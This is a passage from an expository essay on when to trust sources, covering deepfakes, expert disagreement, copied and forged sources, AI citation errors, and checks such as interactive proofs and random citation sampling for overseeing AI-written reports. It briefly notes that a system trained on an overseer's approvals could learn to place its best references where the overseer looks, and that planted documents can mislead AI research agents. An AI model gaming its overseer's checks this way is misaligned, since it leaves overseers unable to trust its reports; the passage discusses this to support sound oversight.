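This is a demanding standard. By the same reasoning, if there were one good forger in town, no shopkeeper would know that their banknotes were genuine. Even someone who accepts that conclusion can still trust the notes, because it can be reasonable to act on a belief that falls short of knowledge. The person with the two medicines needs to know how likely an error is and how much harm it would do.

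### Deepfakes and the value of recordings

People have long used recordings to settle disputes that testimony can't. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) explains that people trust video partly because faking it used to take so much time and money. The philosopher Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry. He uses Brian Skyrms's account of information, in which a signal carries information by changing how probable things are.

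Suppose a video shows a minister taking a bribe. There was a 20% chance of such a video surfacing if the minister took one, and a 0.1% chance if not, because a forger would have needed a film crew and a double. The video is then 200 times as probable if the accusation is true as if it is false, a figure called the *likelihood ratio*. A viewer who thought the accusation 10% likely beforehand should now think it about 96% likely. If cheap software raises the chance of a forged video to 5%, the ratio falls to 4, and the same viewer should think the accusation only about 31% likely, even if the video is genuine. The video is now much weaker evidence, but it still roughly triples the probability that the accusation is true.

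Looking more closely at a video may not reveal whether it is fake. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* cites research in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos, and overestimated their ability to do so.

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, is more worried about how deepfakes affect ordinary testimony. Recordings sometimes correct testimony directly, as when Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his own office showed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the investigation. Rini thinks an indirect effect matters more: people describe public events more carefully when they know that someone may have filmed them. If anyone can dismiss a recording as a deepfake, they have less reason to be careful. Recordings, like paintings, would then be only as credible as whoever supplied them, and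 premise 3 would be true of recordings too.

On this view, fakes can do harm without fooling anyone. In late 2018, Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months. Opponents said the video was a deepfake. Rini thinks it was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to an attempted coup.

People have doctored photographs for more than a century and testimony has survived, but Rini argues that deepfakes are different because film grips people more than still pictures do, and because deepfakes weaken a traditional remedy. Someone who doubted one recording could ask for a second from another angle, and a forger with the right software can now supply that too. Other philosophers are cautiously optimistic and argue that photographs and videos are still reliable on the whole. *Deepfakes and Democracy* also rejects the usual pessimism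 about elections, but because it holds that the pessimists have looked for the threat in the wrong place and even understated it.

Fallis's analysis suggests that both sides may be right about different videos. A clip from an unknown account has lost most of its value as evidence, because anyone could have made it. Footage from a broadcaster has lost much less, because the broadcaster would lose viewers and lawsuits over a forgery, although the viewer is now partly trusting the broadcaster. Looking five or ten years ahead in 2020, Rini predicted that we might soon have little reason to trust strangers. Convincing fakes are now easy to make, but people still ask strangers for directions, so her prediction looks too strong, at least when strangers have no motive to lie.

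### Goldman's novice and two experts

Default trust gives no help when two people who both seem to be experts contradict each other, because the hearer cannot believe both. Goldman asks how a novice could reasonably choose between them without becoming an expert, and lists five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments each expert gives, and how each answers the other;
2. agreement from other experts;
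3. assessments by people who judge expertise, including formal credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

He was writing in 2001 about experts who really existed. A novice reading online today may also have to ask whether the expert, the degree and the list of past successes are real.

**Arguments.** Novices can rarely judge an expert's premises, but they can watch two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other doesn't, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first knows more. He gives less weight to quick, smooth answers, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce those without knowing the subject. AI systems can now write a fluent reply to any objection within seconds, so a novice who only counts unanswered objections may learn only which side used AI. Arguments are still useful when the novice can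 follow a step and see that it fails.

Agreement among experts adds weight to a claim only when the experts are at least partly independent of one another, and one person can now invent a dozen of them. Credentials are easier to check because somebody else keeps the record. A forger can print a medical degree, but can't easily add a name to the official register of doctors. A novice who checks the register is still trusting a source, but it is a better one if the suspected forger can't alter it. This check would not have exposed Reuben, whose position was genuine, because a credential is evidence of training and only very weak evidence that a particular set of data exists.

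**Interests.** Goldman cites a 1999 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Knowing who paid for a study therefore helps a novice judge it. A disclosure that a drug company paid for the work is believable, since hardly anyone would invent one. But forgers do not disclose their interests, and a dishonest author would, like an honest one, report having no conflicts of interest.

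Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, and they are also the hardest to fake if the novice keeps the record. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. A person who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something. A record that the expert supplies is much weaker evidence, because anyone can publish many forecasts and later delete the failures. There are also many claims that a layperson can never check just by looking. For example, someone who takes two medicines together and feels fine has learned little about a reaction that affects one patient in 500.

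Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, also object that Goldman assumes competent and unbiased novices, unlike real ones. They cite Hugo Mercier's review, which found that people do consider a speaker's past performance, incentives and access to the facts, much as Goldman recommends, but they add that some groups systematically depart from this. They also describe Elizabeth Anderson's more hopeful argument that laypeople with internet access and basic research skills can tell whom to believe about climate change, for instance by noticing that those who deny it avoid peer review. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, arguing that trying to pick the right expert will not reliably leave a novice with a better-justified judgement.

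The climate case is easier than Goldman's because almost all the experts agree and their institutions are long established and easy to find. When two unfamiliar researchers disagree about a drug combination, a novice may do best to suspend judgement and ask a pharmacist what to do in the meantime.

### "Do your own research"

Many people instead conclude from the possibility of deception that they should rely on no expert at all. In *Do Your Own Research*, Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022) describe the slogan as a way to answer questions without depending on other people's answers. The earliest use they found was by Bill Cooper, an American conspiracy theorist, who told his audience to "read everything, believe nothing until you can prove it with your own research". Cooper's advice restates premise 1 but omits the regress argument's conclusion that such research would get nowhere.

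Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, argues that following this advice tends to destroy knowledge, even when people work hard at it. He describes online groups opposed to COVID-19 masks that banned outside interpretations of the data and held tutorials on analysing the raw figures. Expertise is very narrow, so even a specialist in a neighbouring field may misjudge the evidence. A layperson who tries to assess it may come to believe something false, or may meet plausible objections they can't answer, which may undermine their justification for a true belief they already held.

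Levy makes an exception for *shallow research*, his term for consulting reliable sources written for non-experts to find out whom to believe. Someone who comes across a Holocaust denier can read a historian's popular book about him without having to visit the archives in Berlin. Levy also thinks laypeople can gain understanding from looking at the evidence itself, provided they do it "dogmatically", that is, without expecting to overturn the expert view.

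Ballantyne and colleagues add psychological reasons for caution. People may research a question out of curiosity, but also to calm anxiety, feel in control or gain standing in a group. Research can satisfy all of these needs without reaching the truth. Levy cites Ballantyne and Dunning, who warn that novices soon become overconfident in their own judgement. Ballantyne and colleagues also suspect that criticism makes some people more committed to doing their own research, because they hear it as an attack on thinking for oneself.

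Blanchard, in *Playing the Expert*, calls much lay research "epistemic cosplay". Two amateurs arguing about the origin of COVID-19 each recite points memorised from their favourite experts, which adds nothing to what the experts have already said. Blanchard thinks laypeople should side with a clear expert majority where there is one and otherwise suspend judgement. Patients who read up on their own treatment are different, because they know more than their doctor about their own history and about which risks they would accept.

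Defenders of lay inquiry often concede that experts are the better route to knowledge and point to other benefits of inquiring for yourself. Winokur (2025), in *Inquiring for yourself for others*, lists several from Jonathan Matheson, including understanding why a claim is true and being able to deal with objections to it later. Winokur adds that other people can learn how to inquire by watching a careful novice do it.

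The more serious defence is that experts are sometimes wrong together. Goldman mentions Robyn Dawes's attack on the mental health profession, whose members held impressive credentials for skills that Dawes found little evidence they had. Researchers in several sciences have recently found that many accepted findings do not hold up when others repeat the experiments. This *replication crisis* led Levy to weaken his claim that deferring to an expert consensus is a reliable way to gain knowledge. He now says only that it is much more reliable than doing one's own research. He argues that even when the authorities are unreliable, amateurs can be expected to do no better.

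The Reuben case supports him on that point. Patients who researched the drug combination themselves in 2007 would have found the same papers that misled their specialists. To do better than the experts, a layperson needs something they lack or have ignored. Patients sometimes have this when the question is about their own symptoms. According to Winokur, Levy also accepts that marginalised groups may have to do their own research to be heard among the experts.

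Much of the checking that a careful user of an AI assistant does is not lay research in Levy's sense. A user needs no view on pharmacology to open a paper and see whether it exists and matches the assistant's report. This check shows the user whose word they would be taking, which anyone needs to know before deferring to experts. Levy's argument is against the next step, in which the user decides from the blood-test results that the researchers drew the wrong conclusion. His advice does assume that a layperson can recognise the reliable sources. He admits that shallow research can mislead people where the public sources are bad, as with newspaper opinion pages on climate change, but he sees no reason to expect deeper research to do better there.

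### Whether an AI answer is testimony

An AI answer is testimony in the broad sense, but some philosophers use the word more narrowly. On the *assurance view*, a speaker who tells you something invites your trust and guarantees that it is true, and this guarantee is part of what justifies your belief. Giving a guarantee requires intentions about what the hearer will believe and why, so an AI system without such intentions would offer no assurance, however confident its wording. Alessandra Tanesini, as described in Levy's *Against Intellectual Autonomy* (2023), similarly distinguishes *informants*, who are answerable for their beliefs, from mere *sources of information*, which are not. A thermometer is a source of information in this sense, and an AI assistant may be one too.

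Neither view implies that people can't learn from AI answers. Lackey describes a creationist teacher who tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe it, but she follows the textbooks, and her pupils seem to gain knowledge that she lacks. An assistant without beliefs could pass on knowledge in much the same way if its answers reliably followed good sources. Critics of the assurance view add that an eavesdropper has as good a reason to believe the speaker as the person addressed does, even though the speaker guaranteed the eavesdropper nothing. If so, the lack of a guarantee does not make an AI answer worse evidence.

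Whether a source is a person or an AI system affects whether users are entitled to trust it by default. Reid bases default trust on a human disposition to tell the truth, and Rini traces part of our trust in strangers to their fear of becoming known as liars or fools. Neither reason carries over directly to an AI system, although the company behind it has a reputation to lose. Burge's principle, taken literally, covers anything intelligible that is presented as true, which would include AI answers and the aliens' notebook.

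If an AI answer is more like an instrument reading, something close to premise 1 applies to it after all. People trust a thermometer because somebody calibrated it, and the equivalent for an assistant is testing its answers to similar questions. However, a thermometer that is right at 20 degrees will be about right at 21, while an assistant that is right about 50 common medicines may be wrong about an uncommon one, and its wording may not reveal the error.

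The classification also affects who is accountable for a false statement. A pharmacist who gives bad advice can be asked to explain it, and may lose customers or a licence. When a thermometer misreads, people blame the manufacturer or whoever should have checked it. Several parties could be accountable for a false AI answer, including the company that built the system, the business that offered it to the public and the person who passed the answer on. Researchers whose paper the assistant cited are responsible only for what they wrote, not for what the assistant attributed to them.

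When an overseer approves an AI-written report, readers may take the overseer's word for what it says. Rini observes that anyone who testifies implies that they mean what they say and know what they are talking about. Readers who see the overseer's name on the report will assume both, and may therefore trust its 40 citations even if the overseer opened only three of them.

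## When many agreeing sources count as one

According to premise 3 of the regress argument, every reason for trusting a source comes through other sources that someone could equally have fabricated. Many people would reply that fabrications wouldn't all agree. If the person with the two medicines finds the same answer in three papers, a hospital leaflet and a second AI assistant, it seems unlikely that somebody made up all five, though how unlikely depends on why they agree.

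### What independent agreement is worth

The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the best-known version of this reply in 1946. He imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who tell the same detailed story without having talked to each other. One alone would persuade hardly anyone, but together they can make the story highly probable, because it is hard to explain their agreement unless the story is true. The detail matters because two liars who only have to answer yes or no can easily agree by chance. Lazic (2026) points out in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism* that two lying witnesses are very unlikely to invent the same unusual story separately.

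Lewis's witnesses must be *independent*, meaning that, given the truth of the matter, what one says does not depend on what another says. Independent sources often still agree, because the same facts influence all of them. Two thermometers in a room both show 21 degrees because the room is at 21 degrees. They would no longer be independent if someone adjusted the second to match the first.

Bovens and Hartmann's *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* gives a mathematical model of such witnesses. Each source is more likely to affirm a claim if the claim is true than if it is false, and when independent sources affirm the same claim, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose each source affirms the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. One source then gives a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7, two give 7.1 and five give 135. Someone who thought the claim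 10% likely should think it 23% likely after one source affirms it and 94% likely after five do.

This works only if each source has some connection with the truth. Bovens and Hartmann call a source a "randomizer" if it in effect flips a coin to decide whether to affirm a claim. Its ratio is 1, and a thousand randomizers that happen to agree still give a ratio of 1. Agreement can therefore strengthen evidence only when the sources already provide some, however weak, which is a problem for coherentists who hoped that mutual support would be enough on its own.

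Sources often fit together without saying exactly the same thing, and a closer fit seems to make them more likely to be right. Bovens and Hartmann consider a search for a body in Tokyo, using a map divided into 100 equally likely squares. In the first case, one witness puts the body in squares 41 to 60 and the other in squares 51 to 70. In the second, the witnesses name squares 50 to 60 and 51 to 61. Both pairs of reports overlap on the same ten squares, but the second pair is more coherent because it includes little else. With the probabilities used above, the body is 43% likely to be in those ten squares given the second pair, compared with 37% given the first.

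Now suppose the witnesses name squares 26 to 60 and 41 to 75. These reports overlap more than the first pair, but both are vaguer, and which pair's coherence gives more support to its conclusion depends on how reliable the witnesses are. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that coherence can rank only some sets of reports against each other. Erik Olsson later proved that even for independent witnesses of Lewis's kind, no informative measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal. Readers therefore still need to know how reliable and how independent the sources are, even when they fit together well.

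### When one party may have written them all

The ratio of 135 assumes that nobody coordinated the five sources. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that one party wrote all of them and made them affirm the claim whether or not it was true. Let *f* be the chance of a single author, *n* the number of sources, and *a* and *b* the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. The likelihood ratio is then:

(f + (1 − f)aⁿ) ÷ (f + (1 − f)bⁿ)

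The first bracket is the probability that all the sources affirm the claim if it is true, and the second is the same probability if it is false. Either one party wrote all the sources, in which case they certainly all affirm the claim, or they are honest and each happens to affirm it.

| Agreeing sources | Ratio if certainly independent | Ratio with a 1% chance of one author | Ratio with a 10% chance of one author |
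|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 19 | 14 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 51 | 23 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 135 | 27 | 3.9 |
| 10 | about 18,000 | 12 | 2.0 |

If there is a 10% chance that a single author wrote all the sources, five agreeing sources raise belief in a claim from 10% to only 30%. Three agreeing sources would have raised it to 33%.

The ratio eventually falls because honest sources make mistakes. Even if the claim is true, ten honest sources will all affirm it only about 11% of the time, while a fabricator's ten sources always will. For someone who began undecided about the claim, the probability that a single author wrote all the sources therefore rises from 10% to 40% after five agree and to 67% after ten.

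Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in a model of police line-ups. Using earlier experiments, they estimated that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, for instance because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that in a biased line-up each witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%, however many more agree. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. The researchers relate this to a rule in the Talmud, under which the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant whom every judge found guilty.

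Some disagreement can therefore be reassuring, although a fabricator who knows this will add a dissenting source. If the fabricator in the table never writes one, a single dissent rules the fabricator out. In that case, nine sources that affirm the claim and one that denies it give a ratio of about 1,900, compared with only 2 if all ten affirm it.

Unanimity isn't suspicious when honest sources would almost never deny a true claim, as with the capital of France. As more sources agree, the ratio then rises towards a ceiling of 1/*f*, so a 10% chance of a single author limits it to 10. Gunn and colleagues describe a similar limit in cryptography, where programs check whether a number is prime by running a quick test many times. A prime always passes, and a composite number passes each run at most a quarter of the time, so repeating the test can make the chance of a composite passing every run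 as small as anyone likes. But more runs on the same machine don't reduce the chance that a memory fault makes the program accept every number. The researchers put that chance at about 2.6 in 10 trillion over a month, which is more than a trillion trillion times the error rate that designers aim for.

These calculations assume that the fabricator is equally likely to act whether the claim is true or false. Real fabricators often have more reason to act when it is false, since a company whose drug combination works can publish honest trials. Suppose the chance of a single author is 2% if the claim is true and 18% if it is false. The ratio then peaks at about 2.6 with three sources. It drops below 1 at nine, which means that the agreement counts against the claim, and is about 0.7 at ten. With still more agreeing sources, someone who began undecided would end up thinking the claim about 10%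 likely, because only a tenth of the fabrications in this example support true claims.

Once a few sources agree, a checker usually gains more from finding out where they came from than from finding more. In both columns of the table that allow for a single author, ten sources are weaker evidence than five. With five sources, evidence that cuts the chance of a single author from 10% to 1% raises the ratio from 3.9 to 27.

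### Followers, copies and false identities

Several sources can also count as one when nobody has fabricated anything. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more by asking the followers, however many there are, because they would agree with him even if he were wrong. A follower's agreement adds evidence only if the follower is more likely to repeat the guru's claim when it is true than when it is false.

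A source that partly relies on another can still add evidence if it is more likely to repeat true claims than false ones. Suppose a pharmacist repeats 90% of a specialist's true claims but only 60% of the false ones, having caught the other errors. The pharmacist's agreement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1.5, on top of the specialist's own support. If the pharmacist repeated everything, the agreement would leave the odds unchanged.

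Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, cite a real case like the guru's. A study of blogs that deny climate change found that more than 80% of them relied on one person, a self-described polar bear expert who had never done any relevant research.

Counting votes is therefore a poor way to combine sources. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a web search for the height of Mount Everest, in which the most common answer was 29,035 feet and the correct one, 29,029, was in the minority. The methods it surveys estimate each source's reliability from its answers to many questions and give reliable sources more weight. They usually have no answer key, so they rate a source by how often it agrees with answers that other highly rated sources support. This is close to the epistemic circularity described earlier. Websites that copy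 one another could raise each other's ratings unless the method also checks for copying.

Shared errors or odd wording can reveal copying. Independent sources often agree on what is true, but they have little reason to share a misprint. Mapmakers have added nonexistent streets to their maps so that they could tell when a rival had copied them. A patient who finds the same odd sentence about a dose on six websites should probably count the six sites as one source.

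On a computer network, one party can also pose as many. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) is about networks in which computers give tasks to strangers. A computer can guard against a dishonest stranger by giving the same task to several and comparing the results, but this fails if the strangers are really one machine. Douceur calls forging multiple identities a *Sybil attack*. He proved that without a trusted authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under conditions that large networks can't realistically meet.

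One possible defence is to demand work that a single machine could not do alone, such as solving many hard puzzles at once. But a machine with ten times the resources of the weakest honest one can pass as ten machines. If the tests take place one after another, even a weak machine can pass as any number, because it can finish one puzzle before starting the next. Another defence is to accept newcomers when enough existing members vouch for them, but an attacker who gets enough false identities accepted can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others.

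Readers on the web used to have a rough version of the puzzle test, because writing fifty detailed articles under fifty names took a lot of work. AI systems have made it easy. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate the attack. The authority has to ensure that nobody gets two identities, which in practice requires a manual or in-person check, and it has to cancel stolen identities.

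Such an authority is a *trust anchor*, meaning a person, key, instrument or institution that people trust without further checking and that other checks depend on. The official register of doctors is one. So agreement among strangers does not answer premise 3 by itself. The checker also needs a reason to think the strangers are different people, and hearing from more strangers does not provide one.

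### Whether people discount copied sources

Yousif and colleagues tested whether people notice that an apparent consensus rests on one source. In their first experiment, 240 American adults read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same articles, except that all the optimistic ones cited the same expert. A third group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic article. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agreed that the economy would keep improving. Average ratings were 15 points higher than the third group's when the articles cited four experts, and 13 points higher when they cited one expert four times. Readers were fairly good at identifying which experts the articles had cited, so forgetting does not explain the result.

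Readers may have had a sensible reason for their ratings. Journalists are supposed to check an expert before quoting one, so four journalists choosing the same expert could be a sign that the expert is good. To make that inference less plausible, Yousif and colleagues ran a version with student essays about a Swedish tax policy. The difference between several sources and one repeated source was still only a point. The researchers concede that readers could have assumed the students picked the most persuasive source.

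In another version, half of the participants said beforehand that articles citing different sources are more believable than articles that all cite the same one. Among them, four experts raised ratings by 20 points and one repeated expert raised them by 14. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison included only about 80 people and could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

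People did much better when the articles were about whether a bear had appeared at a school. Several witnesses raised ratings by 23 points, while one witness cited repeatedly raised them by only 4. One person's sighting is obviously still one sighting however many newspapers report it, but this seems less obvious with an economist's forecast. The question about the two medicines is probably more like the forecast, because most patients have little idea how researchers reach their conclusions.

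Later work suggests that people notice copying if it goes on long enough. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed participants mock social media posts about genetically modified crops. The first few supporting posts raised confidence about equally whether they cited one expert or several. As the supporting posts increased to ten, confidence levelled off when they repeated the same expert but kept rising when they cited different ones. A second experiment, with posts opposing the crops, found the same pattern. Both experiments used one topic that few people have strong views about, so the pattern may not hold for more divisive topics.

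In *How Convincing Is a Crowd* (2025), 78 American adults judged 60 real claims, and almost all of them moved towards whatever consensus they saw. Connor Desai and colleagues report that only 23% of the participants consistently gave more weight to independent sources. Explaining where the experts' conclusions came from may help. Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* describes an experiment in which the illusion shrank when people learned how the original sources had used evidence. But few web pages supply this information, and a search for a false claim may return mostly low-quality pages that repeat it.

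### Agreement among AI systems

People who doubt one AI assistant can ask another, and an overseer can have several models review the same report. This helps most when the models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Overlapping training data probably explains part of this.

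Invented references are an exception, because models seldom invent the same one. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for papers on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, then looked up almost 70,000 citations in three scholarly databases. He confirmed 16.5% of the titles that only one model named, 87.4% of those that two models named, and 95.6% of those that three or more named. Asking the same model three times also helped. He confirmed 28.6% of the titles that came up once and 88.9% of those that came up at least twice.

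Lewis's argument explains the pattern. A model that invents a paper can choose from thousands of plausible combinations of titles and names, so two models rarely invent the same one. A well-known real paper appears many times in models' training text, so several models can recall it.

Models from the same company are less independent here too. For each pair of models, Naser measured what share of the titles named by either model had been named by both. The share was 15 to 25% for most pairs, but 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano.

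The 16.5% figure makes single models look worse than they are. More than half of the citations that Naser counted as hallucinated closely resembled a real paper, and a web check of 75 such near matches found that 71 were genuine. Some of the improvement from agreement therefore probably comes from filtering out garbled titles of real papers. Requiring agreement also favours famous work and will discard some real but obscure papers. Naser tested mostly smaller models without access to search. Naser also checked only that papers existed, so even a paper that all ten models named might not support the claim attached to it.

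Deliberate planting defeats this filter because a planted document really exists. Any model can find it, and several models that do will probably describe it the same way. Several chatbots repeated the invented skin condition bixonimania, and a user who asked one after another could have mistaken their agreement for confirmation. In the earlier formula, whoever planted the document is the single author who affirms the claim whether or not it is true. AI research agents that search on a person's behalf can find the same planted page.

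A reference invented by accident can also have the same effect as a planted one. Naser warns that when an invented reference gets through peer review, later authors may copy it from the published paper. If enough of them do, models could learn it from those papers and begin to produce the same reference.

An overseer can be fairly confident that a paper exists if three models from different companies each name it from memory. If the models searched the web instead, the overseer needs to see which pages they opened, because three answers based on one page count as one source.

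## Checks that do not depend on trusting the source

Someone who is told that 8,051 equals 83 times 97 can multiply the two numbers, and then it doesn't matter who said so or how many others agree. This suggests a second reply to premise 3, the claim that someone could equally have fabricated every other source. A *local check* is a small test of one part of a claim or argument that the checker can do without trusting whoever made it.

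Local checks work even on documents that readers otherwise have to take on trust. Suppose one of the assistant's three papers reports that 20 patients rated their pain in whole numbers from 0 to 10, with an average of 3.47. Twenty whole numbers add up to a whole number, so their average must be a multiple of 0.05, and the reader can tell without asking anyone that 3.47 is impossible. The error may be innocent, because 3.47 would be possible if one patient had dropped out and the researchers had averaged the other 19 scores. A forger who invents 20 separate scores and averages them will pass the test.

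### What each kind of check still relies on

| Claim | How to test it | What the checker still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A proof or computation | Follow the steps or redo the sum | Their own care, and any software that does the work |
| A prediction | Wait and watch | A dated record of the prediction, and a clear view of the outcome |
| A physical measurement | Measure again | The instrument, and having the right object to measure |
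| A signed record | Verify the signature | The signer's honesty, the secrecy of the signer's key, and whoever vouches that the key is theirs |

Each of these checks replaces trust in the person making the claim with trust in something else. This helps if that person could not easily have tampered with that thing, a condition Wheeler's second compiler also had to meet.

These checks can help the person with the two medicines answer only minor parts of the question. A home monitor will show how the medicines affect that person's blood pressure, but not what happened to the 60 volunteers. A signature on the paper would show who issued it and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the results are real, because Scott Reuben could have signed all 21 of his fabricated articles.

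### Interactive proofs with a fallible checker

Many arguments are too long for a checker to follow in full. In the 1980s computer scientists began to study what a weak checker can learn from a powerful party it does not trust. In an *interactive proof*, a prover with unlimited computing power makes a claim, and a verifier with very little computing power asks it questions, usually at random so that the prover cannot prepare. A good system is *sound*, meaning that the verifier rarely accepts a false claim whatever the prover does, and *complete*, meaning that an honest prover can usually get a true claim accepted.

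Freivalds' check is a simple random test. Suppose an AI system has multiplied two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Redoing the work by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. The verifier instead picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the second table and then the first, and compares the result with the AI system's answer multiplied by the same column. This takes about three million steps. If the answer is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, so ten repetitions miss an error less than once in a thousand.

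The classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, put a person in the verifier's place and allow for mistakes. For each check, their model uses the highest chance, *q*, that it passes a false claim when done correctly, and the lowest chance, *c*, that the person does it correctly. In the worst case, a check done incorrectly always passes the claim, so a false claim gets through one check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

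Their running example is a conference schedule that an AI system has drawn up and says contains no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement. Each session must fit the recorded availability of its speakers and room, and no two sessions that share a speaker or room may overlap. The organiser then draws one requirement at random, asks the AI system to point to the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. Suppose Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organiser draws the requirement that these two sessions not overlap, the check fails whatever the AI system replies. With *J* requirements, each draw has at least a 1 in *J* chance of exposing a conflict, so *q* is 1 − 1/*J*.

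The organiser rejects the schedule at the first failed check. Each passed check counts as evidence, and a check that a false claim would seldom pass counts for more. The organiser accepts once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance, and rejects if time runs out first. Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees for this procedure:

- If the claim is false, the chance of ever accepting it is no higher than a limit the organiser chose beforehand, even if the AI system adapts its answers to the questions.
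- If the claim is true, the chance of accepting it is at least the product, over all the checks, of the chance that the AI system answers adequately and the chance that the person checks correctly. This holds only if there is time for enough checks.

The second guarantee shows why more checking is not always better. Suppose the person does each check correctly 95% of the time, a correct check catches a false claim half the time, and the AI system always answers a true claim adequately.

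| Number of checks | False claim passes them all (at most) | True claim passes them all (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 95% |
| 3 | 14% | 86% |
| 5 | 4% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.0003% | 36% |

After ten checks, a false claim has almost no chance of being accepted, but a true claim's guaranteed chance has fallen to about 60%. Reviewers can improve this by repeating any failed check before they reject a claim, since many failures will be their own mistakes.

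The schedule is harder to check than the multiplied tables because only one of its 40 requirements has a conflict, so most random draws miss it. An organiser who is right 95% of the time would need 125 draws to hold the chance of false acceptance to 5%, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim would fall to about 0.2%. Going through all 40 requirements once would be much quicker. Freivalds' check works because one wrong entry affects half of the possible tests, whereas Lee's double booking affects only one requirement. Isolated errors like this are one reason debate researchers want a second AI system to point to the faulty step.

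Organisers can follow up anything that looks suspicious instead of drawing every question at random, as long as they fix beforehand the chance that a given round will use a random draw. Only the random draws support the guarantee, so each round contributes less to it.

Breaking a review into small checks can also help when one large check is too demanding. In simulations without human participants, Zhang and colleagues compare a person who multiplies two tables directly with one who spends the same effort on five of Freivalds' checks. The direct method accepts a wrong answer up to 6.2% of the time, above their 5% target, while the five checks accept one at most 3.3% of the time. But they assumed how mentally taxing each task is, and when they halved that figure for the direct method, it met the target too. They also cite earlier experiments in which each judge saw one step of an argument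 and the combined verdict was unreliable, so it is unclear how much real reviewers gain from splitting up the work.

### Sampling the 40 citations

The overseer with the 40-citation report can use the same idea by opening some of the citations at random. If the overseer opens ten and only one of the 40 is invented, the chance of finding it is 25%. If eight are invented, the chance of finding at least one is about 92%.

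| Invented citations among the 40 | Chance of finding at least one by opening 10 | By opening 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 70% | 95% |
| 6 | 85% | 99% |
| 8 | 92% | 99.8% |

Sampling is therefore a good way to judge whether a report is generally careless, but a poor way to find one invented reference. The overseer would have to open 38 of the 40 citations to have a 95% chance of finding it. A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it seems. If nine of the citations were invented, a sample of ten would still miss all of them about 5% of the time.

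The overseer has to pick the citations to check at random, and should do so after the report is finished. An overseer who always opens the first ten will learn nothing about the rest, and a system trained on that overseer's approvals could come to put its best references first. It makes sense to open every citation that the main conclusion depends on and then sample from the rest. If one turns out to be invented, it usually makes sense to open them all, since a report with 39 good references is worth repairing.

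Opening a citation shows that the paper exists, but not that it supports the claim or is true. An overseer who checks only for existence may also be looking for the rarer fault. At Jeong's rates, 40 citations would include on average about 0.3 that lead nowhere, compared with four to six attached to the wrong paper.

### Machine-checked proof

Proofs should be the easiest claims to check without trusting anyone, but AI systems now produce more of them than people can read. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Many came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step, and a proof that passes is as good as any other, even if its source is known to lie.

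Writing proofs this way used to be very slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had written in 11 days.

People can accept a machine-checked proof without trusting whoever wrote it, but they still have to trust the formal statement of the theorem, the definitions it uses and the checker.

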